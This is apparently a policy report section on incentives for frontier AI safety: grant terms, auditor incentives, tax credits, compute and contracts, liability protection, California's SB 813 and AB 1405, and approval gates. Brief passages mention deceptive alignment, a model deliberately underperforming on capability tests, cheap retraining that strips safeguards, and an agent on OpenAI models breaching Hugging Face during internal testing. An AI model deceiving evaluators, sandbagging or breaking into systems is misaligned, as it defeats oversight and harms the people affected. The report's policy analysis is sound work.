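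Grant terms can follow this approach by treating concealment differently from failure. A developer that reports a problem should get time to fix it, while one that hides a problem should repay the whole grant. If the penalty were the same for both, the developer would have less reason to look for problems.

### Self-attestation and independent checks

The cheapest method is self-attestation, in which the developer signs a statement that it has complied. Mitch and colleagues describe two American programmes in which this worked badly. In HIPAA's early years, the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor authentication, which requires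 a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

Independent checks can fail too. When researchers tested automated scanners used in the payment-card industry, some repeatedly missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Governments may also have too few inspectors. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but the staff who investigate violations shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered only 60, while breaches increased. Delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use unapproved cloud services.

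Inspectors also need legal power. For years, the electricity industry's own standards body ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow. The body asked for stronger powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise such companies.

These cases support independent checks by organisations with enough staff, technical skill and authority, but they mostly show whether companies followed the rules. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to determine which programmes made companies hardest to attack.

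### What an auditor gains by looking hard

An outside auditor also needs a reason to do the job well. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this in *Both Eyes Open* with a model of private regulators, which are firms the government licenses to check AI companies. The model builds on the race between safe and unsafe developers that Han and colleagues used to compare rewards and punishments. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe work, and the AI companies see that decision before choosing how careful to be.

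The government can offer regulators a bounty, paid only when they catch an unsafe company. Or it can use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, which pay every regulator but take the money back from one that misses unsafe work. The table applies their formulas to their main example. Good tools cost one unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, poor tools cost nothing and catch none, and the government's payment is 1.2 units.

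| How the AI companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, poor tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, poor tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a bounty, a regulator earns money by catching unsafe companies, but good tools deter companies from being unsafe. The regulator has then paid for tools that bring in no bounties, so regulators stop investing in them and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty could make good tools profitable while every company is unsafe, but once companies adapt, the regulator loses a full unit however large the bounty is. A bounty also gives regulators a reason to exaggerate what they find.

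Vigilant incentives solve this problem when companies respond to the regulator's effort, because only a regulator with good tools keeps its payment. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good tools divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that poor tools catch an unsafe company. In the example, p is zero, so any payment above one unit is enough. If poor tools caught half the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 units.

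Unsafe work can still return under this scheme, because if the companies become safe regardless of the regulator's effort, a regulator earns more by neglecting its tools, as the first row of the table shows. The government also needs its own inspectors to discover what its regulators missed.

Bova and colleagues do not model collusion, but they expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. That is a good reason for the agency to choose and pay the auditor. It could offer a fixed fee, re-examine a sample of the auditor's work and take the fee back if the auditor missed a breach it should have found. No one has yet shown that this works on real AI developers. But the reason the bounty fails in the model seems likely to apply in practice, because a company can usually tell how thorough its auditor is.

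A government body may be better than a private auditor at testing for dangerous capabilities because it can use classified knowledge and keep its test questions secret. CAISI could run those tests while a private auditor checks records and security controls, which takes more time but requires less secrecy.

### Rewriting a vague condition

Suppose a draft agreement for the $10 million grant requires the grantee to "follow best practice in AI safety." Almost any conduct would comply, because the industry has no settled standard. Mitch and colleagues note that AI companies' security policies draw on a patchwork of different standards.

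The first improvement is to name the model: "The grantee shall follow best practice in testing Model X." This stops the developer from pointing to good work on another product, but the developer could still test an early version less capable than the one it sells. The condition should cover the version the developer intends to release and require testing to start again if that version undergoes substantial further training.

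The agency also has to replace "best practice in testing" with a specific act, so that it can check whether the developer did it. It might write, "The grantee shall give CAISI access to the release version of Model X for 20 working days and answer every severe finding in writing." Payment then depends on giving access and answering the findings rather than on a high score, so the developer has less reason to train the model to pass the test.

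As evidence, the developer should hand over records of its own tests, including the failed runs, so that it cannot report only its best results. It should also supply digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions of the model's weights. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the two codes differ, the developer has to show what changed.

An auditor can check these records, but the agreement should say who appoints and pays it. With dates and consequences added, the condition might read:

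> **1. Access.** Before releasing Model X, the grantee shall give CAISI 20 working days of access to the version it intends to release, with and without safeguards. Access shall begin by 1 March 2027. If the grantee then trains the model further, using more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training, the 20 days shall start again. **2. Response.** Before release, the grantee shall answer in writing each finding that CAISI has marked as severe under the attached test plan, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. **3. Evidence.** Within 10 working days of release, the grantee shall give the auditor all its test records, fingerprints of the tested and released weights, and a log of any training in between. The agency shall appoint the auditor and pay it a fixed fee. **4. Payment.** The agency shall pay $4 million on signature and $6 million when the auditor confirms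 that the grantee has met clauses 1 to 3. **5. Breach.** A grantee that misses a deadline and reports it within five working days shall have 30 days to correct the failure. A grantee that conceals a severe finding or supplies a false record shall repay the full grant.

The clause limits the developer's delay because it requires the developer to provide 20 days of access, whether or not CAISI finishes its tests in that time. It also lets the developer release a model with a known flaw if it explains the decision. Officials who want the power to stop that release need an approval gate.

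The two sides would be most likely to disagree about what counts as "severe". If the agency fixed the definition permanently in the contract, new capabilities would soon make it outdated. The chemical-plant programme went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance, and some companies found that the standards no longer applied to them. A better arrangement would let CAISI revise the test plan until 30 days before access begins and then hold both sides to that version.

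## Choosing what to offer: grants, tax relief, computing power, contracts and legal protection

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic was taking in $10 million about every 80 minutes. A grant of that size might persuade a university laboratory to open its models to inspectors, but it would hardly matter to a company that large. An agency could attach the same condition to a tax credit, computing power, a contract or protection from lawsuits. The type of offer affects which developers want it, who pays for it and how it can fail.

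### Grants

A grant condition can cover research that the grant does not fund. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together in a laboratory. An institution that takes NIH money for any such research must follow the guidelines in all of it, including projects that a company or charity pays for. It must also have a biosafety committee, with at least two outside members, review the experiments. If one laboratory breaks the rules, NIH can cut off money for other recombinant DNA projects at the institution or require prior approval for each of them, so a university has a strong reason to supervise even scientists who have never had an NIH grant.

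Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, raised the penalty for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Agencies must add terms to their life-science grants that let the government immediately end a violator's current federal funding and bar it from new life-science grants for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier for the government to sue over a false assurance under the False Claims Act and seek triple damages. These terms raise L in the compliance inequality because a recipient that cheats can lose future grants as well as its current one.

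Neither set of conditions binds a company that takes no federal research money. In the same order, the president told officials to write a separate strategy for privately funded research and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with this gap in 1977 when it required laboratories throughout the city to follow the NIH guidelines.

Most frontier AI development falls into the same gap. Suppose a $10 million grant required the recipient to test every model it trained, at a cost of $2 million each. A university that trained two models would spend $4 million and also protect its other federal funding. A company that trained 20 would spend $40 million and have no other grants to lose, so it would decline. Extending a condition to all of a recipient's work raises the cost of complying without increasing the benefit. A company that still wanted the money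 could apply through a small subsidiary, unless the agreement also bound the parent.

Grants do more when they pay people outside the frontier companies. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave the budget office 30 days to look for existing grant money that could support AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Such a grant pays for a defensive tool but need not change how anyone trains or releases a model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund independent evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on the developer it examines. A few million dollars could pay for a lot of testing, although the evaluators would still need the developers to give them access.

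### When both sides want to change the terms

Another problem with a grant large enough to move a rich company is that the government may later exchange its conditions for a stake in the company. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip-making in the United States. Intel signed an award of up to $7.86 billion in November 2024, with payments tied to progress on its factories. It had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the Trump administration combined the unpaid $5.7 billion with $3.2 billion from a related defence programme and invested the total of $8.9 billion in Intel for just under 10% of the company. The government gave up its rights to reclaim the first $2.2 billion and to share in profits, and it dropped most of the project milestones.

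When it applied, Intel had not expected to hand over shares. But it got the money sooner and with fewer conditions, so neither side had much reason to defend the original ones. The limits Congress had written into the Act lasted better. For example, Intel still could not spend the money on share buybacks.

A safety condition that exists only in the award agreement could disappear in the same way. If a new administration finds a testing requirement inconvenient and the developer never liked it, the two can agree to delete it. Congress would have to act to remove a condition it had put in the statute.

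### A tax credit for safety research

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on a specified activity. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for a tax credit that he and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal designed for AI safety research. "Catalytic regulation" is his term for rewards meant to direct competition between developers towards safety. He argues that rewards are easier to pass than mandates in a deregulatory period, and that the research they pay for would help later legislators decide what to require.

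Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money but spent it on more profitable drugs. Hundreds of treatments for rare diseases won approval in the decades after the Act. Arbel thinks AI developers have the same allocation problem. He writes that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A tax credit would make it a little cheaper to grant the safety team's request each time a research director divided up engineers and chips.

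The comparison has two weaknesses. The Orphan Drug Act also gave a successful company seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit cannot account for all those new drugs. And officials can usually tell which drugs qualify, because the main test is whether the disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. They have no similarly simple test for distinguishing research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable.

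Arbel also considers this the most serious objection. He and Eyal rely partly on audits and signed statements to address it. He adds that developers already have every reason to spend on capability, so it would be irrational to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal. This is a fair answer to the worry that the credit would pay for a faster race. It is less convincing on relabelling, which takes no elaborate scheme. Under a 25% credit, a company could claim $10 million by relabelling $40 million of work it was doing anyway.

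A law could narrow this loophole by listing the work that qualifies, such as protecting weights or giving outside evaluators access, and by requiring approval before the company spends the money. The credit should also apply only to increases in safety spending. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and a 25% credit leads it to spend $120 million. A credit on the whole amount costs the Treasury $30 million for $20 million of extra work. If only spending above $100 million qualifies, the cost falls to $5 million, and the developer still saves 25 cents on each additional dollar.

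The credit works best on companies with taxable profits. A loss-making start-up gets nothing straight away unless the law lets it take the credit in cash, and most universities pay no income tax.

Arbel would also offer a credit to customers, perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI services with a safety certificate. This could influence foreign developers too, since the certificate would depend on the product, not its maker's location. He points out that foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances and cars to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. But the credit would go to existing customers as well as new ones. If half of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualised revenue came from eligible buyers, a 10% credit would cost $3.25 billion a year for that supplier alone. The proposed certificate would also cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share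 its developer's aims, and no one has a dependable test for that resistance.

Prizes would cost far less. The Baldrige award, a federal honour for well-run organisations, carries no cash, and an analysis for the government put its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. Arbel proposes a similar presidential medal for AI safety and a public leaderboard, and argues that companies cannot easily fake the achievements behind them. Companies could still game a leaderboard based on test scores, since some scores rise with general capability. A panel that judged published research would be harder to fool. Winners would also have to publish some of their methods or tools, which rivals could then copy.

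### Computing power, chips and sites

Public computing programmes mostly help people who cannot buy their own computing power. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers access to chips, data and models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to offer computing power and grants for research on keeping AI systems under control. Both programmes attach conditions to the project, so a university that wins computing time for one experiment does not have to change how it trains its other models, though an agency could add a clause like NIH's. California's Senate Bill 53 also set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, whose stated purposes include safe AI, but the plan is not due until January 2027.

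The largest developers already buy hundreds of thousands of chips, so time on a public cluster would not interest them. They want electricity, land and permits, and officials control some of the delays in getting these. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) supports a proposal to ease federal permitting for large computing centres if their operators meet strict cybersecurity requirements. President Biden took a similar approach in January 2025 with an order that offered federal sites for AI data centres on terms that included security standards and evaluation of the models for national security risks. President Trump revoked the order that July.

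Offering faster construction in exchange for safety commitments suits a rich laboratory and costs the government little money. The security commitments are fairly easy to check, since inspectors can visit the building and test its network. But faster construction also speeds up the AI race, so the government should ask in return for protections that matter more as models improve, above all secure model weights.

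Control over chip exports gives the United States some influence over developers abroad. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let approved data-centre operators import large numbers of advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case licences to export some advanced chips to China if, among other conditions, the chips are independently tested and the buyer has security procedures. These conditions are meant to stop diversion and military use, so a buyer could meet all of them and still release a model without safeguards.

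Some researchers would build the checks into the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends hardware that can prove what it is running, and limits on computing jobs that lack such proof. This would raise the chance of catching a cheat without relying on the buyer's own records. Ball objects that such a mechanism in every advanced chip would be at best a government-mandated security hole and at worst a way to monitor all AI computing. He notes that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through a wiretap system required by law. His objection is strongest against a universal requirement, and weaker when buyers can choose whether to accept monitored chips in return for an export licence or a subsidy.

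### Federal contracts

Federal agencies already put conditions on the AI they buy, but few of those conditions concern catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy, contain the main conditions.

- M-25-22, from April 2025, requires contracts to stop suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. Agencies must also guard against becoming dependent on one supplier.
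- M-25-21, from the same month, requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to monitor them afterwards. These are systems that affect such things as a person's rights or safety.
- M-26-04, from December 2025, requires suppliers of large language models to meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. They must also provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how they built and tested the model.

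M-25-21 makes the agency responsible for testing, and the testing concerns the agency's own use of the system. None of the three memoranda requires a supplier to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, to protect the model's weights or to follow its own safety framework. Agencies could add those terms to new contracts without waiting for Congress, at little public cost unless suppliers raised their prices or stopped bidding.

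Contract terms have the most influence on a start-up whose main customer is the government, and less on a frontier developer with billions in other revenue. To make the offer more attractive, Arbel proposes giving companies with good safety records priority in procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Some of these benefits cost the government almost nothing, and companies cannot buy them elsewhere.

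A supplier can limit the effect of a contract's safety terms by making a separate version for the government and leaving its commercial product unchanged. The contract should therefore cover the underlying model as well as the version an agency uses. If an agency buys through a reseller, the terms have to bind the company that trained the model, or they may backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe.

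Purchasing terms also change with the buyer's aims. In March 2026, when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic peaked, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a clause requiring suppliers to license their AI for any lawful government purpose. Such a clause might force a developer to drop a restriction that its own safety framework requires.

### Protection from lawsuits

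A government can also offer protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for injury or damage. Under the plan in Ball's paper, a public commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one, pass its checks and undergo an annual audit. In return, no one could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

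The protection would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or to harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a system that escaped during testing. Consumer protection and civil rights law would still apply. The private body could withdraw a certificate from a developer that stopped complying, and the commission could withdraw the body's licence if the body ignored violations.

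Ball has several objections to leaving these cases to the courts. People can misuse general intelligence in so many ways that it is hard to say which harms a developer should have foreseen. Phone companies are not liable for fraud committed by telephone, and he thinks AI is the same basic kind of technology. Injured people tend to sue the richest company involved, even when a smaller one was more to blame. About half the money awarded goes to legal fees and other costs, whereas a federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85% to victims. He also worries that juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards through a series of unusual cases.

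The value of legal protection depends on how much a developer has to lose. If a company expects a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, full protection is worth about $100 million a year to it. A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose only that much, so at the same risk full protection is worth about $200,000 a year. The government pays for little beyond running the commission. The main cost falls on people the developer injures, because they lose the right to compensation.

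### Does protection make developers less careful?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the first version of a California bill that followed a similar plan, and sets out the case against it. It argues that developers, once certified and safe from lawsuits, would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certificate required, and that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there.

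Suppose a certified developer finds a flaw that would cost $10 million to fix, and fixing it would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. The repair would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the public would want it. If victims would win 60% of their lawsuits, the repair would save the developer an average of $12 million in damages, more than it costs. If the developer were fully protected from those lawsuits, it would save no damages by making the repair.

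Supporters sometimes offer a compromise called a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. If that cut victims' chance of winning to 20%, repairing the flaw would save the developer only $4 million. The developer would still leave the flaw alone unless the certifier or customers made it act, or it felt morally obliged to.

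Ball's plan relies on the certifier to supply the missing pressure to fix known flaws. A good certifier could order a repair before anyone was hurt, while a court acts only after the damage. A developer that ignored a known flaw might also be found reckless and lose its legal protection. But the plan requires an audit only once a year, and Ball notes that developers change their models almost every week, so the certifier would need some form of continuous monitoring to keep up. He expects AI to make that possible, though this was still a forecast when he wrote.

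To deter lax certification, he proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, every company it certified loses protection. A careful developer would then avoid a certifier known for leniency, because another client's accident could expose the developer to lawsuits. But the commission may hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would strip protection from half the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Developers that doubted the commission would act could still choose the lenient certifier.

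Some of the criticism applied to the bill more than to Ball's plan. The bill's first version made certification a defence to any claim for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally, and it protected companies that used the AI as well as those that made it. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a taxi company that bought a certified driving system, noticed serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the taxi company or the developer. Ball's plan would not protect that taxi company, because it covers only developers and leaves out self-driving cars.

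He also suggests weaker versions. Full protection could stop at a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, companies would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would keep some deterrent against the worst accidents, but it would also make the offer less valuable to the companies that could cause them, and some might decline it.

### What California enacted

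California's legislature removed the protection when it rewrote the bill, SB 813. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the revised bill on 9 September 2026. The table shows how the final law differs from the original bargain.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private assessors | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Certification is a defence unless the harm was intentional |
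| May 2025 | The attorney general | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the evidence shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new AI safety commission | No protection |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency, with no new commission | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until January 2028 to write rules for approving expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire these auditors. A judge or jury may consider an audit, but under the law it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm, so it does not give the developer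 a safe harbour. Consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards, so the clause may change little.

The clause could even discourage some developers from commissioning audits, because it applies to any audit carried out under a recognised standard, whether or not the result was favourable. If a developer paid for an audit, learned of a weakness and did not fix it, an opponent might use the report against it.

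The second law, AB 1405, deals with auditors. From January 2029, no one may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's controls for compliance with state law without joining a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or seeking a job with the developer during an audit. They also cannot assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the developer within the previous year. Each report must list weaknesses, explain what the auditor could not examine and describe whether the developer followed its own safety rules. The auditor must keep supporting records for ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register.

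Both laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, which prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor next time, as Bova and colleagues would expect. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and neither law requires the findings to go to the state or the public. The annual reports that SB 813 requires cover an auditor's methods, funding and governance.

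So far, the new laws provide a supply of auditors but do not themselves require audits. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Business groups had called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and objected that it lacked standards for both audits and auditors, a complaint the new laws partly address. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring yearly audits of large frontier developers, and a draft federal bill would require audits twice a year by licensed verifiers.

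A government could also use an incentive to create demand for certification. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and public purchasers might be enough of a reward. A state that bought AI only from developers with a recent audit would add some financial reason to be audited and leave victims free to sue. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice get an easier way to show that they meet existing legal duties, which also gives them a reason to accept scrutiny while they remain liable for harm.

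### Matching the offer to the developer

Open-weight developers are the hardest to fit into any of these schemes. They publish their weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. This means the developers cannot meet a condition that requires them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous version. Retraining can also weaken the safeguards built into a model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. That model was closed, but its owner let customers retrain it. The method also worked on an open model, where the developer has no means of stopping it.

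The useful conditions therefore apply before release. An agency could ask the developer to take dangerous material out of the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed and let outsiders see the results before it publishes the weights. Computing power is a good incentive at that stage because the developer needs it to train the model. Gomes argues that subsidised access to monitored computing would keep more activity where officials can see it than restrictions alone, which push people towards foreign providers and private machines. But the agency loses this leverage when training ends, so it should schedule the tests while the developer still needs something from it.

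Legal protection could also matter a great deal to open-weight developers. Ball argues that negligence law would treat them harshly, because a victim could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer. He would let them have their own certifier and standards. But some leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and American grants, contracts and legal protection have little influence on them.

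The table gives a rough judgment of what each offer can do. Some developers belong in two columns, because a rich company may also publish its weights.

| Offer | Rich laboratory | Start-up | University | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Weak unless it runs to billions | Strong if it covers the full cost of complying | Strong, and can bind other research | Useful for testing before release |
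| Tax credit | Moderate if it makes a profit, with a high risk of relabelling | Weak unless payable in cash | Almost none | Depends on its profits |
| Computing power | Weak for public clusters, strong for faster permits and electricity | Strong | Strong | Strong until training ends |
| Federal contract | Moderate, mainly through access and reputation | Strong if the government is a main customer | Weak | Weak, since an agency can download the model without a contract |
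| Legal protection | Strong if it blocks large claims | Modest, as it has few assets to lose | Weak | Potentially strong if the standards suit published weights |

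## Designing an approval gate

An approval gate is a stronger incentive than most governments could afford to buy, because a rich developer can turn down a grant, tax credit or federal contract but cannot easily give up the right to release its next model. In the example based on Anthropic's revenue, a 30-day delay cost about $270 million. A developer might cheat to avoid that delay, but if getting caught meant losing a year of the new model's sales, about $3.25 billion, even a 10% chance of detection would bring the expected loss to $325 million, more than the delay would cost. But a badly designed gate can hold back safe products, and officials may never notice.

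### What a gate does before any refusal

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an AI gate modelled on aircraft certification, opens with a drug disaster from 1937. The American company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

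From then on, a company had to consider toxicity long before it applied for approval. Most candidate drugs now fail in trials and never reach an application, so counting refusals understates the gate's effect. A frontier developer would have the same reason to plan ahead. If it knew that the gatekeeper would want evidence about biological weapons, it could remove dangerous material from the training data at the start, which is probably cheaper than repairing a finished model.

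In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons for acting this early. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and models can spread quickly. The options they listed included licences for release, and possibly for development, but they warned that a government could over-regulate as well as move too slowly.

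In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a licence that depends on them. They argue that simply copying drug regulation would work badly for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed substance, while officials would struggle to say where one AI product ends and the next begins. Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, some harms could spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for a single product. They suggest that governments learn from lighter regulation and better tests before relying on an approval gate.

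### Wrongful approval, wrongful refusal and products never submitted

*Certified Safe* supports its aviation model by citing the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. It also predates a collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. Flying is still very safe, but a gatekeeper can approve a dangerous product, and its approval may persuade others to stop checking.

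A wrongful refusal is harder to notice than a wrongful approval. The people a drug would have cured seldom learn that it existed, while the victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can sue. Officials therefore have a personal reason to refuse when in doubt. Sometimes refusing is the right decision, as when the FDA's Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects.

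Even a good test could lead officials to refuse more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 20 models a year reach the gate and one of them is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average, officials would refuse 2.8 models a year, and 1.9 of those would be safe. If each wrongly refused model were delayed a month while its developer showed it was safe, at $270 million a month, the mistakes would cost about $513 million a year. The gate would still be worthwhile if a dangerous model would cause more than about $570 million of damage.

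Some companies never apply for approval because the evidence would cost more than they expect to earn. Suppose a specialised model would earn $40 million if approved, has a 70% chance of approval, and needs evidence costing $30 million. The company's expected earnings would be $28 million, less than the cost of the evidence, so it would not apply. A safe and useful model could be lost this way without the agency recording a refusal. Officials can reduce this loss by publishing exactly what evidence they want, which raises an honest applicant's chance of approval, and by accepting cheaper evidence for less capable models.

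### What triggers the gate

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. President Biden's 2023 order required reports at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

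Computing power is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a first filter, but acknowledged that better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing. A fixed computing threshold would therefore miss more of the dangerous models over time, and might also catch many harmless ones.

A capability trigger is closer to what the public cares about, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the gate applies. The developer might avoid running the test, or the model might deliberately do badly on it. If the threshold is secret, as it is under Executive Order 14409, the developer also cannot plan for it.

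Basing a gate on developer size spares small companies, but size is weak evidence about any particular model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, no model would meet the revenue test on its launch day. That may be acceptable for a shutdown power, but it would defeat an approval gate, which has to cover models before release.

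A combination works better than any of these triggers alone. Developers could register every model above a computing threshold, and a short capability test could then determine which ones need a full review. Registration takes little effort, so officials could set the threshold low and still reserve most of their time for the models that worry them.

### Training, internal use or release

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers gates at three points: before training, before a developer publishes the weights, and before it offers access through an API, a connection that lets customers use a model the developer keeps on its own machines. *Certified Safe* would start at the earliest of these and follow the model throughout:

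1. Before training, the developer describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows that it has agreed security measures in place. The regulator then authorises training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
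4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may release it and what it must keep doing afterwards.

An early gate protects against theft of the weights and against dangerous use inside the company. However, there is no model to test before training, so officials would have to rely on forecasts. They would also hold power over research that might never lead to a product.

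A release gate uses better evidence and interferes less, but it can miss serious accidents that happen before release. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test that used an unreleased OpenAI model, so a release gate would not have prevented it. The shutdown bill that followed two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach has a similar gap. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

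A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Fully reviewing every internal experiment would be impractical, since researchers may try many versions in a week. Officials could instead require permission before a model above a stated capability level gets internet access, works without close supervision or helps build its successor. These are the points at which an unreleased model can start to affect people outside the company or speed up the next round of development.

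A gate at the developer, at any stage, cannot settle every question about how a model is used. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that checking models at the developer can stop dangers that customers would not detect in time. But the developer often does not know the local law, contracts or internal approvals that make a particular action acceptable. A gate is therefore better suited to dangers that come with the model itself, such as help with a biological weapon, than to decisions about a particular use, such as whether a hospital should let a system order medicine.

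### Who must prove what, and who decides

When it is uncertain whether a model is safe, a gate that requires the developer to prove safety delays the release, while one that requires the government to prove danger allows it. This choice matters most when tests are poor, as they still are for loss of control. A middle course is to require the developer to explain its release decision but not to get anyone's agreement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including European ones, already require companies to give their reasons for releasing a model.

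The wording of the legal test can shift the burden as much as any rule about proof. Several American proposals would let the government act only against an "imminent" danger. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to kill a million people would cause 1,000 deaths on average, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent. Fathom (2026), which favours independent verifiers, welcomed one of these bills but wanted officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

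An agency, a court or a private body could make the approval decision. An agency can hire specialists and act quickly, but its leaders answer to politicians. A judge is more independent and must give reasons, but has no laboratory and relies on experts the two sides bring. If Congress had required a judge's order, the Commerce Department could not have restricted two Anthropic models on its own authority in June 2026.

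Private certifiers help when there are too many products for officials to check. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that frontier AI does not yet have this problem. There are roughly five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner than a new industry of auditors could. Government staff would also be easier to keep independent than auditors whom the developer pays.

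### Deadlines, appeals and recall

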